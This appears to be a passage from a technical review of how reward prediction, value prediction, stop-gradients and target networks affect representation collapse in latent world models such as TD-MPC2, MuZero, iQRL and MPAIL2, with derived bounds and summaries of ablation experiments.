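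Freed and colleagues make the same point about their own results. They use a noisy, limited-capacity latent state to remove irrelevant detail. Yu and colleagues chose a 69-layer encoder partly because very deep networks tend to compress their inputs.

Encoders often merge bisimilar states in practice. When Gelada and colleagues gave DonutWorld four identical tracks, the latent state became almost independent of which track the agent was on. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested more directly which features an encoder keeps, by varying a feature's predictability separately from its relevance to control. A model trained with reward kept exactly the relevant features, including one outside the agent's control, which a linear classifier could read from the latent state with 100% accuracy. Under four predictive objectives without reward, accuracy on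 that feature was about 51%, close to chance, although the latent states spanned roughly 40 dimensions.

### How far apart the latent states must be

Two latent states that differ by a billionth satisfy the theorem, but they would be of little use to a planner or for recognising a goal. Adding errors to the proof gives a minimum distance. Assume that, for every observation and action:

- The reward head is wrong by at most e_r.
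- The predicted next latent state is within e_d of the encoded one.
- The reward head has Lipschitz constant L, so moving the latent state by a distance δ changes the predicted reward by at most Lδ.
- The latent dynamics are non-expansive, so applying the same action to two latent states never moves them further apart.

Take two states and apply the same k actions to both. Let δ₀ be the distance between their latent states at the start and δₖ the distance after k steps. At each step, the dynamics add nothing to the distance, and the prediction errors add at most e_d for each state:

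δₖ ≤ δ₀ + 2ke_d

If the rewards then differ by D, the two predicted rewards must differ by at least D − 2e_r. This requires

D − 2e_r ≤ Lδₖ ≤ L(δ₀ + 2ke_d)

and therefore

δ₀ ≥ (D − 2e_r − 2kLe_d) / L

With D = L = 1 and both errors at 0.05, states whose rewards differ immediately lie at least 0.9 apart. Images with seven and eight objects, whose rewards differ after three removals, lie at least 0.6 apart. This minimum distance shrinks as the difference in reward comes later, to 0.4 at k = 5 and zero at k = 9. At that point the bound no longer rules out merging the states, though the encoder may still keep them apart.

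The bound weakens quickly if the dynamics are expansive. If each step can multiply distances by 1.2, the minimum at k = 5 drops from 0.4 to about 0.06. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the same kind of reasoning to bound how one-step errors grow when a model predicts several steps ahead.

A steep reward head also weakens the separation requirement. With L = 100, even states whose rewards differ immediately need to be only 0.009 apart, and TD-MPC2's loss has no term that limits L. Shrinking all latent states shrinks both e_d and the minimum distance, so 0.4 means little unless we know how widely the latent states are spread.

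### The DeepMDP bounds

Gelada and colleagues had already proved related bounds in 2019, for random as well as deterministic environments. Their DeepMDP model learns by predicting rewards and the distribution of next latent states. It measures the error in the predicted distribution by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. In a deterministic environment, this is ‖d(h(o), a) − h(o′)‖, whose square is the consistency loss.

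Their first bound concerns the values of two states under a policy that acts on latent states. If the model's value estimate changes by at most K per unit of latent distance, then

|Q(x, a) − Q(y, a)| ≤ K‖h(x) − h(y)‖ + 2(e_r + γKe_d)/(1 − γ)

With zero errors, two states with different values can't share a latent state.

Another bound uses a bisimulation metric, a graded measure b(x, y) of how differently two states behave. It is zero exactly when x and y are bisimilar, and it grows with the size of the reward differences and how soon they appear. In a deterministic environment, it satisfies

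b(x, y) = maxₐ [ (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)| + γb(f(x, a), f(y, a)) ]

so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, b does too. For non-expansive dynamics, the DeepMDP bound becomes

b(x, y) ≤ L‖h(x) − h(y)‖ + 2(e_r + γLe_d/(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and both errors at 0.05, the error term in the DeepMDP bound is 10. Since b can't exceed 1, the bound can't rule out any two states sharing a latent state. Both errors would have to fall below about 0.005 before it could. With errors of 0.05, the step-by-step bound still separated seven objects from eight by 0.6, because it adds up errors only until the rewards differ, while the DeepMDP bound adds them up over an infinite future. The advantage of the DeepMDP bound is that it covers stochastic environments and doesn't require a known sequence of actions that tells the states apart.

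All of these bounds assume a limit on the largest error anywhere, but training reduces average error. Gelada and colleagues also proved a version that uses average errors over the states a policy visits. Its error term grows as the states being compared become rarer. If two states each account for one step in a thousand, the term is a thousand times larger than in their first bound, given errors of the same size. Low average error therefore gives little protection to states the agent rarely visits.

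Gelada and colleagues also tested the DeepMDP losses by adding them to C51, an agent that learns Atari games by predicting the distribution of returns. C51's scores improved on most of 60 games. Predicting the next latent state worked better than reconstructing the current image or predicting the next one. But C51's return predictions trained the same encoder, so we can't tell from the scores how many of the useful distinctions came from reward prediction.

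## What value prediction adds

A reward head predicts only the next reward, while a value head predicts the agent's whole expected return. In theory, value prediction doesn't require the encoder to keep any information beyond what reward prediction and the consistency loss together already require. It helps when training is imperfect, because it can push the encoder to keep information about rewards that come after a short rollout ends.

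### States with equal values

Take a discount factor of 0.9 and two states, x and y. Every action in x pays 0.9 immediately and nothing afterwards. Every action in y pays nothing now, and the next step pays 1. Their values are equal:

Q(x, a) = 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9

Q(y, a) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

If the encoder gives x and y the same latent state, the value head can still predict both values exactly, but the reward head can't predict both immediate rewards exactly, because they are 0.9 and 0.

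Researchers had studied this way of merging states long before latent world models. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) compared five rules for treating different states as one. The strictest rule preserves rewards and transitions and is equivalent to bisimulation, as *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows. A looser rule merges x and y if Q\*(x, a) = Q\*(y, a) for every action a, where Q\* is the value function of the best possible policy. The loosest requires only that x and y have the same best action.

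Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* uses a small grid world to show how much each rule discards. The state includes the agent's horizontal and vertical position, a colour and a counter. The colour affects only the reward for an action that the best policy never takes. Preserving all optimal action values requires keeping the colour and both coordinates, but not the counter. An abstraction that preserves only the best action and its value can also discard the colour. Preserving the best action alone leaves just the horizontal position, and planning with that abstraction can produce a bad policy. When states are merged only if their optimal action values are equal, the best policy for the merged states is also optimal in the original environment.

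Learned values are rarely exactly equal, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) studies merging states that are only similar. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) shows that if optimal action values within each group differ by at most ε, the values computed from the merged states are wrong by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 1.

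Equal values are enough for choosing actions, but a world model must also predict the next state. The agent moves from x to a state with value 0 and from y to a state with value 1, so the consistency loss separates x and y even without a reward head.

This holds for any two states with different rewards. In a deterministic environment, with f(x, a) again the next observation,

r(x, a) = Q\*(x, a) − γ maxᵦ Q\*(f(x, a), b)

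Suppose the value head is exact, the consistency loss is zero, and x and y share a latent state. Then x and y have the same value, and their successors also share a latent state and so have the same value. Since the reward equals a state's value minus the discounted value of its successor, x and y must have the same reward. Value prediction alone preserves less information than reward prediction and consistency together, but value prediction with consistency preserves as much.

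### No further separations at zero loss

Value prediction doesn't require a model to distinguish bisimilar states either. In a deterministic environment, two bisimilar states yield the same rewards under any sequence of actions. Q\*(x, a) is the highest discounted return over all sequences that begin with a, so it is the same for both states. Gelada and colleagues note that bisimilar states have equal optimal action values in random environments too.

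An encoder with one latent state per bisimulation group can fit rewards, optimal values and next latent states perfectly. If an encoder already satisfies the reward and consistency losses, predicting exact optimal values as well does not require splitting a group.

However, agents estimate the value of their current policy, which may not be optimal, and this value can differ between bisimilar states. Two Asteroids frames that differ only in the asteroids' colours are bisimilar, but a policy that fires only at red asteroids will earn more from one than from the other. In *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that if a policy treats bisimilar states alike, those states have the same entire distribution of returns, and therefore the same value.

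The policy network in TD-MPC2 receives only the latent state, so it can respond to colour only if the encoder has kept it. If the policy does respond, the value loss trains the encoder to keep colour, even though it is irrelevant to the task. Old data could have a similar effect in agents whose value targets include several recorded rewards, because the agent may have chosen the recorded actions using an earlier encoder that kept different details.

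### Value equivalence and MuZero's loss

So far the question has been which states an encoder may merge. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked a related question about the model itself: how wrong can its predictions be without affecting value calculations? For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, define the Bellman update

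(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

where π chooses a. This is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, with v supplying that value. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they give the same update for every policy and function in the set.

Adding policies and functions leaves fewer equivalent models. Only the true model remains when all of them are included, but many can remain when the list is short. In an environment with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Grimm and colleagues' bound allows up to 36,000 of these to remain undetermined even when the model gives correct updates for every action and ten linearly independent functions. Determining all of them takes 100 such functions.

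Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, considered a weaker requirement, that the model give the correct value function for each policy in a set. If it does so for every deterministic policy, planning in the model gives an optimal policy for the environment. The model's transitions can still be badly wrong. In a grid of four rooms, one such model moved the agent diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow, and still gave every policy its correct value. The requirement also doesn't constrain what a model predicts for features that never affect value.

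This theory helps to explain MuZero, which has no consistency loss. Leaving out its policy term and using squared errors, as Grimm and colleagues do, MuZero minimises

Σₖ [ (v(zₖ) − Vₖ)² + (R(zₖ, aₖ) − rₖ)² ]

with the value target

Vₖ = rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₖ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿv′

Here v(zₖ) is the predicted value of the latent state after k model steps, and v′ is an estimate from tree search, n steps later. The full loss has a third term, which trains a policy network to match the actions the search favoured. Unlike the policy loss in TD-MPC, this term also trains the encoder.

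Under a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that a low MuZero loss implies accurate values for the policy that collected the data. This may not be enough for optimal planning. If the only optimal policy is not among those the model was trained to value, the model may undervalue it, and a planner using the model will then choose a worse one. They therefore stored past policies and trained MuZero to predict those policies' values as well, which slightly improved the median score over 57 Atari games.

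### Rewards beyond the rollout

TD-MPC2 trains on three-step rollouts, so the reward loss on the current segment does not depend on a reward 20 steps ahead. The consistency loss can still carry the distinction back one transition at a time, but prediction errors weaken it. In the earlier example, the guaranteed distance between two latent states had fallen to zero by nine steps.

Value prediction provides a more direct route. Suppose the policy earns a reward of 1 after k steps from x and nothing from y, so their values differ by γᵏ. If the value head is wrong by at most e_q and changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, then the distance δ₀ between the two latent states satisfies

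δ₀ ≥ (γᵏ − 2e_q) / L

With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and e_q = 0.05, the minimum is about 0.81 at nine steps and about 0.5 at 50 steps. It falls much faster with γ = 0.95, TD-MPC2's setting for Meta-World. The minimum is then 0.53 at nine steps, and the guarantee disappears after about 45 steps.

An error of 0.05 is optimistic for a value head, since TD-MPC2's value estimates can be far too high. But if the head overestimates two states by the same amount, its predictions for them still differ by the correct amount.

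How quickly the encoder receives this signal depends on the value target. In one set of MuZero experiments, the rollouts were ten steps long, but the value targets included 50 recorded rewards on Cart Pole and 30 on a simulated lunar lander. A reward 40 steps ahead in Cart Pole could therefore affect the encoder as soon as it entered the replay buffer. TD-MPC2's target includes only one recorded reward and bootstraps the rest from value estimates. Information about a distant reward then has to pass back through successive value estimates, and it can stall if the encoder has already merged the states in between.

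Liu and colleagues added a loss, computed without bootstrapping, that trains an encoder to distinguish state-action pairs with different returns. For Atari games, they cut each recorded episode wherever the agent received a nonzero reward. They then trained a classifier to tell whether two state-action pairs came from the same segment, a proxy for having similar returns. Adding this loss to standard agents improved results on Atari and DMControl when data were limited. This suggests that information about returns can improve an encoder, though the agents didn't use a TD-MPC-style world model.

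### Dependence on the current policy

Reward depends on the state and action, but value also depends on what the agent will do next. For example, if a robot arm's policy never pushes the block, its value function can still distinguish block positions on the marked spot and one push away, because Q is defined for any first action before the policy takes over. All positions further away have a value of zero. Reward and consistency could still separate many of them if the replay buffer contains the necessary pushes.

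As the policy improves, distant positions acquire different values, and the encoder has to start separating them. It is also under less pressure to preserve differences that affected values only under an earlier policy. The consistency loss also depends on the policy, because the policy determines what data is collected, but the correct next observation for a recorded action stays the same when the policy changes.

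The policy also affects which errors matter most in training. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a chain of positions with a reward at one of them. Values generally differ from one position to the next, so a rule that requires equal values can't merge them. The paper also studies a softer rule that weights errors in predicted rewards and transitions by how often a policy visits each state. This rule can allow an abstraction that reduces a whole task to a single state.

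### What MuZero's model learns

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how reliable a MuZero model is for actions that depart from its own policy. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole and 30 on a deterministic lunar lander, both with ten-step rollouts, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout with five-step rollouts. They then compared the discounted rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with those from the real simulator.

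Predictions for the agent's own policy were very accurate over short horizons, but errors grew with the horizon, even within the rollout length used in training. He and colleagues conclude that the models weren't fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their data.

They next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments. Each action in Cart Pole is a push left or right, so there were 256 sequences to test from every sampled state. In all three environments, the model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with training, perhaps because the agents' choices became more predictable.

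In Cart Pole and the lunar lander, models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that their own agents eventually learned. A planner can't reliably find a better policy if the model doesn't rate it higher. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because a five-step horizon was too short for the policies' rewards to differ much.

He and colleagues tested the consequences by changing the search. MuZero normally uses its policy network as a prior, which steers the search toward actions the agent already favours. In one condition they replaced this with a uniform prior, so the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the value head's estimates with random rollouts in the model, to isolate the model's contribution.

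| Environment | Uniform prior | Learned policy prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | worked to some extent, but far worse than with the real simulator | better than the policy network alone |
| Lunar lander | failed completely | better than the policy network alone |
| Breakout | failed completely | no better than the policy network alone |

Besides speeding up the search, the policy prior therefore keeps it near actions for which the model is accurate. Results from Cart Pole agents after 2,000 training steps support this explanation, since the sequences explored with the learned prior had smaller prediction errors than those explored with the uniform prior.

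These results show that reward and value prediction can produce a capable agent without producing a model that is reliable for unfamiliar actions. They don't show whether the encoder lost information by merging states that it should have kept apart, or kept those states apart while the latent dynamics predicted the wrong successors. TD-MPC2's consistency loss trains those predictions directly. He and colleagues suggest that models trained with such a loss may generalise better when data are scarce, but they didn't test this.

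### Calibration of value-aware losses

MuZero and TD-MPC train their latent dynamics partly through value errors. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, asked whether minimising such a loss leads to the right model and values. They call a loss uncalibrated if an incorrect solution can minimise it even when the network could represent the correct one.

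The problem arises when the learned model is stochastic, meaning that it samples one of several possible next states. Suppose a state leads to an outcome worth 0 or an outcome worth 1, with equal probability. A correct model samples each outcome half the time, independently of the recorded outcome, so the two disagree half the time and the average squared error is 0.5. A wrong model that always predicts an outcome worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25.

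In general, the expected loss is

(difference in mean value)² + variance of predicted values + variance of real values

Training can reduce the second term by making the predicted outcomes more alike in value. In MuZero-style training, the same loss also updates the value head, so training can lower the error by moving the head's output to 0.5 for both outcomes. This removes the difference in value that the loss was meant to preserve.

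TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 avoid this problem because their latent dynamics are deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues find that value-aware losses are calibrated for deterministic models, even when the environment is random. They also prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic latent model can predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment.

The consistency loss complicates this result because it trains the model to predict the average of the possible next latent states. The value of that average equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. Suppose two equally likely outcomes have latent states −1 and +1 and are both worth 1, while latent state 0 is worth 0. The consistency loss is lowest when the model predicts 0, which gives a value of 0 instead of 1. The value loss is lower for predictions with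 a value closer to 1, so training has to compromise between the two losses or change the encoding.

For stochastic models, Voelcker and colleagues propose sampling several predictions, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting that variance from the loss. They recommend training the model with this corrected loss and the value head with a standard temporal-difference loss. On 1,000 small random problems, this combination reliably gave the lowest value error except when the environment was nearly deterministic. On seven control tasks with dog and humanoid bodies, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training for the humanoid but made less difference for the dog.

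Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, although the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that the added randomness makes it harder for the value head to exploit the model's errors. In another of their experiments, training with a value-aware loss was stable without a consistency loss, but the humanoid agents achieved little until the researchers added one.

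## Whether reward and value prediction prevent collapse in practice

Reward and value prediction can prevent collapse, but experiments don't show that they are the main safeguard in TD-MPC or TD-MPC2. Some encoders have kept their latent states distinct without any reward training, and a reward head has not always stopped an encoder from losing latent dimensions. The stop-gradient and the target network could also explain the lack of collapse, because either can keep training from reaching a constant encoder, even though that encoder has zero consistency loss.

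### Why a stop-gradient can work without reward

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a model simple enough to solve on paper. The encoder and the latent dynamics are both matrices, so h(o) = Wo and d(z) = Fz. The agent follows a fixed policy, which means the action can be left out. The prediction error on a transition is

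e = FWo − Wo′

The analysis assumes that the dynamics learn much faster than the encoder, so F is always the best fit for the current W. The encoder then changes in tiny steps that reduce the average ‖e‖² while treating the target Wo′ as fixed.

As in any linear regression, the best-fitting F leaves errors that are uncorrelated with its input, the latent state:

E[e(Wo)ᵀ] = 0

Up to a constant factor, the encoder changes at the rate

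Ẇ = −FᵀE[eoᵀ]

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives

ẆWᵀ = −FᵀE[e(Wo)ᵀ] = 0

The rate of change of WWᵀ is this matrix plus its transpose, which is zero, so WWᵀ stays constant. Each row of W computes one coordinate of the latent state, and WWᵀ determines the lengths of the rows and the angles between them. Rows that start perpendicular and of length 1 stay that way, so they cannot shrink to zero or line up with each other.

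Ni and colleagues extended this result to encoders that read a window of recent observations and actions, with latent dynamics that also take the action as input. The proof works for any target that stays fixed during the update, so it covers both TD-MPC2's stop-gradient and TD-MPC's slowly updated encoder.

Suppose an encoder receives observations with two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The slow feature has a correlation of 0.9 with its own next value, and the fast feature has a correlation of 0.1. The latent state is a single number, z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with equal weights at the start. During training, the slow feature's weight grows and the fast feature's weight shrinks, while w₁² + w₂² stays the same, until the encoder records only the slow feature.

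The stop-gradient removes a force that would shrink the weights. If gradients also flowed through the target, w₁² + w₂² would fall at a rate of twice the average squared error. Neither feature is perfectly predictable, so this error would stay above zero, and the weights would keep shrinking, until both weights reached zero.

### Limits of the linear result

The result in the example depends on the assumption about fast dynamics. If F were stuck at 1, so that the model always predicted no change, both weights would shrink despite the stop-gradient. In practice, the latent dynamics are rarely the best fit for an encoder that is still changing, and the linear algebra doesn't apply to deep networks.

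A constant WWᵀ also doesn't guarantee a useful latent state. Tang and colleagues give each state its own input coordinate and show, under further assumptions, that training favours the directions that are easiest to predict. The easiest direction has the same value in every state, so an encoder can waste one latent dimension on it. The other rows of W can't become constant too because they have to stay perpendicular to that one, but an encoder with a single latent coordinate could become constant without violating the theorem.

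The same algebra applies to a linear reward head that, like F, always fits the current encoder as well as possible. Its errors are also uncorrelated with the latent state, so its gradient leaves WWᵀ unchanged. In this model, reward prediction gives no extra protection against shrinking. Without the stop-gradient, the latent states would shrink even with a reward head, which could compensate by increasing its weights.

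Reward prediction does affect which features the encoder learns. Suppose the reward equals the fast feature in the example. If the reward and consistency losses have equal weight, the encoder turns toward the fast feature. If the consistency loss has four times the weight of the reward loss, as in TD-MPC, the encoder turns toward the slow feature and loses the one that determines reward. The numbers are specific to this example, but it illustrates how an encoder can avoid collapse and still be useless for its task.

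### TD-MPC's ablation

Hansen and colleagues compared four versions of TD-MPC on 15 DMControl tasks, with five runs of each. The agents received state vectors rather than images. All four versions trained the encoder on reward and value prediction, and differed only in what they added:

- nothing
- reconstruction of the state, using a small decoder
- a loss that the paper calls contrastive
- the usual consistency loss

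Reconstruction and the "contrastive" loss both improved on reward and value prediction alone, and the consistency loss gave the most reliable results across tasks.

The name of the third loss is misleading because the loss uses SimSiam, an image-recognition method that doesn't push different observations apart. SimSiam relies instead on a stop-gradient and an extra predictor network. The experiment therefore compared two forms of latent prediction, one of them with additional networks and a weight of 100 instead of 2, and did not test a method that explicitly separates latent states.

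This ablation is good evidence that latent prediction helps an agent that already predicts reward and value. It is weak evidence on whether reward and value prediction prevent collapse, because the version with no added loss has no consistency term, so nothing in its training favours a constant encoder. The ablation does not include a version that keeps the consistency loss but blocks reward and value gradients from the encoder. Hansen and colleagues also measured only returns, which can stay high after an encoder has lost many dimensions.

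### Actor and critic gradients on Cart Pole

Kenneweg and colleagues came closer to making the missing comparison. Their agent learned Cart Pole from images using PPO, a standard algorithm that trains a policy network (the actor) and a value network (the critic). They varied which losses trained the encoder, a vision transformer, and ran each version five times for 100,000 steps.

| Losses that trained the encoder | Result |
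|---|---|
| actor and critic | limited learning, no collapse |
| consistency, actor and critic | fastest learning, no collapse |
| consistency | collapse, no improvement in return |
| consistency and a variance term | slower learning, no collapse |

All versions with a consistency loss used a target network, but the third version still collapsed. The linear theory requires the predictor to keep up with the encoder. The small, two-layer predictor may not have done so, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

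The comparison between the second and third versions shows that gradients from the task can prevent collapse, although these weren't reward-prediction gradients. Cart Pole gives a reward of 1 for every frame in which the pole is upright, so during an episode a reward head could always output 1 and would give the encoder almost no training signal to separate states. The critic has to predict how long the pole will stay up, which requires information about its angle and movement. The actor needs similar information to choose a direction.

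Only part of this result applies to TD-MPC2, where the policy loss never reaches the encoder. Kenneweg and colleagues didn't separate the actor's gradients from the critic's, so value prediction may have prevented the collapse, or policy learning may have been mainly responsible. Task gradients also weren't necessary, because a term that directly encouraged variance prevented collapse without them in the fourth version, although the agent learned much more slowly.

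### Quantized latent states

Experiments with the iQRL agent directly test whether a reward head prevents dimensional collapse. Scannell and colleagues trained the agent's encoder on a consistency loss alone, with targets from a slowly updated encoder. A separate policy and value network learned from the latent states, but its gradients did not update the encoder. The agent did no planning.

iQRL rounds its latent states to a fixed grid, a method called finite scalar quantization. For each latent dimension, the encoder produces two numbers. Each number v then becomes

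round(⌊L/2⌋ tanh(v))

where L is the number of allowed levels and ⌊L/2⌋ is half of L, rounded down. With L = 5, the result is one of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. An input of 0.2 gives 0, and an input of 0.3 gives 1. The main experiments used eight levels for each number, or 64 combinations per dimension, with 512 dimensions for most tasks and 1,024 for humanoid and dog bodies.

Rounding makes training difficult because a small change in v usually doesn't change the output, so the gradient of the rounding step is zero. iQRL uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the rounding when making a prediction but ignores it when computing gradients.

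Scannell and colleagues measured dimensional collapse by calculating the rank of a batch of latent states, which is the number of independent directions they span. They initialised the encoder to start at the maximum rank. The rank stayed close to that level with quantization. Without quantization, it fell in all four tasks they examined, and the agent learned more slowly in three of them and failed completely at making a dog-like body run.

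They then added a reward head and trained it together with the encoder. With quantization, the reward head helped slightly on the dog task and slowed learning slightly on two others. Without quantization, the rank still fell and performance was poor. In these tests, a reward head was neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping the rank high.

Rounding can increase rank without adding information. For example, the points (1, 0.6) and (2, 1.2) lie on one line through the origin and have rank 1, but rounding them to whole numbers gives (1, 1) and (2, 1), which have rank 2. This effect may explain some of the difference in rank between the quantized and unquantized encoders. The dog agent's failure is stronger evidence that the unquantized encoder had lost something important, although quantization could also have helped by making the latent dynamics easier to learn.

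Because discrete codes can still collapse completely, the evidence that quantization works is experimental, with no proof that it prevents collapse. The unquantized agent's encoder had no reward signal and lost rank, contrary to what the linear theory predicts. The agent still learned several tasks, so its target network and stop-gradient evidently left enough information for those.

In their later work on DC-MPC, Scannell and colleagues kept quantization but also trained the encoder on reward, to make the world model's reward predictions accurate. A planner needs a reward model that works on its latent states, which is a practical reason to include reward even if collapse isn't a concern. They also replaced TD-MPC2's latent state with their discrete, stochastic one and improved its scores across 20 tasks, but they didn't show that the improvement came from reducing collapse. Their own agent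 learned from less data with discrete latent states than with continuous ones, and sampling the latent dynamics during training improved the results further.

### When the reward is learned too

*Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case of task gradients causing trouble. Its agent, MPAIL2, learns robot tasks from demonstrations that contain only observations, such as camera images and joint positions. It receives neither rewards nor the demonstrator's actions, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward function that should explain the demonstrator's behavior.

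Like TD-MPC2, MPAIL2 plans in a latent space with MPPI, has five value heads and trains its latent dynamics over several steps. It also takes its consistency targets from the current encoder, with a stop-gradient. The main difference is that neither reward nor value gradients reach MPAIL2's encoder, so its latent state is task-agnostic.

The reward network scores a transition from its two latent states, z and z′. Training lowers

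E_robot[r(z, z′)] − E_demo[r(z, z′)] + β × penalty

The first two terms are the average rewards of the robot's own transitions and of the demonstrations. Lowering the first relative to the second means giving the demonstrations higher rewards compared with the robot's transitions. The penalty stops the network from widening this gap without limit by becoming steeper.

Han and colleagues tested the TD-MPC2 approach by also sending MPAIL2's reward and value gradients into the encoder. They trained this version on images of a simulated robot arm pushing a block, using five random seeds. In four of the five, the latent states of the demonstrations shrank to nearly a single point for part of training, which never happened in the normal version. The three seeds that stayed collapsed longest barely succeeded at the task, and the mean number of successes during training was 100, compared with 244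 for the normal version.

#### How collapse and reward reinforce each other

If every observation has the same latent state c, every transition has the same reward, r(c, c). The reward network can't distinguish the demonstrations from the robot's own behaviour, so the difference between the first two terms of its loss is zero whatever it learns.

The value targets don't prevent collapse either, because they are built from the same rewards. A value head that always outputs r(c, c)/(1 − γ) matches them exactly. The planner then has no useful basis for choosing between plans, so the robot rarely succeeds and collects little experience that resembles the demonstrations.

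A reward supplied by the environment breaks this loop. Suppose the block is on the marked spot in 10% of transitions, and the reward is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If the action doesn't help predict the reward, the best constant prediction is 0.1, with a mean squared error of 0.09. The encoder can't change the recorded rewards, so this error remains until it gives the two cases different latent states. In MPAIL2, by contrast, changing the encoder also changes the rewards.

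Even with a learned reward, collapse isn't the best solution, because the reward loss would be lower if the encoder separated the demonstrations from the robot's own transitions. This may explain why the collapse lasted for only part of training. But the robot's data change as it learns, the reward network changes with them, and the encoder has to adapt to both. Han and colleagues found that the learned reward changed quickly early in training and then settled. They didn't establish exactly how the collapse began.

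#### The effect of rescaling the gradients

The test also combined the losses differently from TD-MPC2. At every update, Han and colleagues rescaled the reward and value gradients to the size of the consistency gradient so that none would dominate. This is a reasonable way to avoid arbitrary weights, but it changes what happens near collapse.

When the latent states are almost identical, the consistency loss and its gradient are close to zero. In TD-MPC2, a large reward error would then dominate the update and could push the latent states apart. Rescaling shrinks the task gradient to match the consistency gradient, so it no longer dominates. If the task gradient is small and mostly noise, rescaling can instead amplify it until it has as much influence as the consistency loss.

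The experiment therefore shows only that reward and value gradients can destabilise an encoder when the reward is learned from that encoder's own output and the gradients are rescaled in this way. It doesn't show that TD-MPC2's losses cause collapse in general. Han and colleagues didn't run the same comparison with a fixed reward, with fixed loss weights or on a second task.

### What MPAIL2's task-agnostic latent state keeps

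The normal version of MPAIL2 is at least as relevant to TD-MPC2 as the one that collapsed, because it used a stop-gradient and avoided collapse without a reward. Han and colleagues also credit its multi-step predictions, the encoder's low learning rate and the normalisation layer at the encoder's output. The low learning rate fits the linear theory, which assumes that the dynamics learn faster than the encoder. The normalisation layer stops latent states from shrinking toward zero but, like SimNorm, still allows them all to be the same.

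In measurements on a real robot, the share of the latent state's variance along a single direction fell from about half to less than a fifth as training progressed, so the latent states became more varied. They still occupied only about a dozen effective dimensions out of 512, though that may be enough for the task of pushing one block across a table.

A world model can avoid collapse and still respond weakly to the actions it is supposed to compare. In Han and colleagues' test, the latent dynamics depended only modestly on the action. Replacing the robot's action with another that the planner might have chosen raised the error in the predicted reward one step ahead by about 9%.

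Another experiment tested whether the model could be reused. After learning to push a block in one direction, a robot had to use new demonstrations to learn to push it the other way. Another robot did the same with a pick-and-place task. The table shows success rates averaged over three seeds, with the best checkpoint chosen after training.

| New task | Starting point | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
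|---|---|---|---|
| Push in the opposite direction | previous model | 90% | 64% |
| Push in the opposite direction | from scratch | 88% | 80% |
| Pick and place in the opposite direction | previous model | 94% | 47% |
| Pick and place in the opposite direction | from scratch | 53% | 43% |

On the pushing task, training that started from the previous model reached its best performance after 60 episodes (about 20 minutes), while training from scratch took 140 episodes (50 minutes). Reusing only the encoder and latent dynamics worked about as well as reusing every network, which is good evidence that these task-agnostic parts contained something useful for the new task.

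At the final checkpoints, the transferred pushing model was worse than the one trained from scratch, and the transferred pick-and-place model had fallen to half of its best success rate. A task-agnostic latent state also wasn't enough without planning. A version of MPAIL2 that acted from its policy network instead of planning trained its encoder with the same loss, but it reached 53% on the new pushing task from scratch and only 14% after transfer.

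These experiments can't show that such a latent state transfers better than TD-MPC2's. None of the transferred models had an encoder trained on reward and value, so the experiments compare reusing a model with training a new one from scratch.

### Target networks or reward?

TD-MPC2 has no target network for its encoder, so its main defence against collapse can't be a slowly updated encoder, but it could be the stop-gradient. Both methods block gradients through the target, and the linear proof treats them alike. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) notes that V-JEPA 2, a reward-free world model, uses both.

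A slowly updated encoder may still be useful even when it isn't needed to prevent collapse, because slower-moving targets can be easier to learn from. When Scannell and colleagues replaced the one in iQRL with a plain stop-gradient, performance fell on some tasks, and the agent struggled to swing up Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. They didn't report whether its latent states had collapsed.

The best evidence that a stop-gradient can prevent collapse comes from MPAIL2, whose encoder received no task gradients but still produced spread-out representations in all five simulated runs. The best evidence for reward prediction comes from the object-counting experiment by Yu and colleagues. Their model had no stop-gradient, and it collapsed when trained on consistency alone but not when it also predicted reward. Either safeguard can therefore work without the other, at least in a simple setting.

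Neither a target network nor reward prediction always prevents collapse. Kenneweg and colleagues' encoder collapsed despite a target network, and iQRL's unquantized encoder lost rank despite having both a target network and a reward head. The iQRL test didn't include value gradients, so TD-MPC2's full set of losses might have done better.

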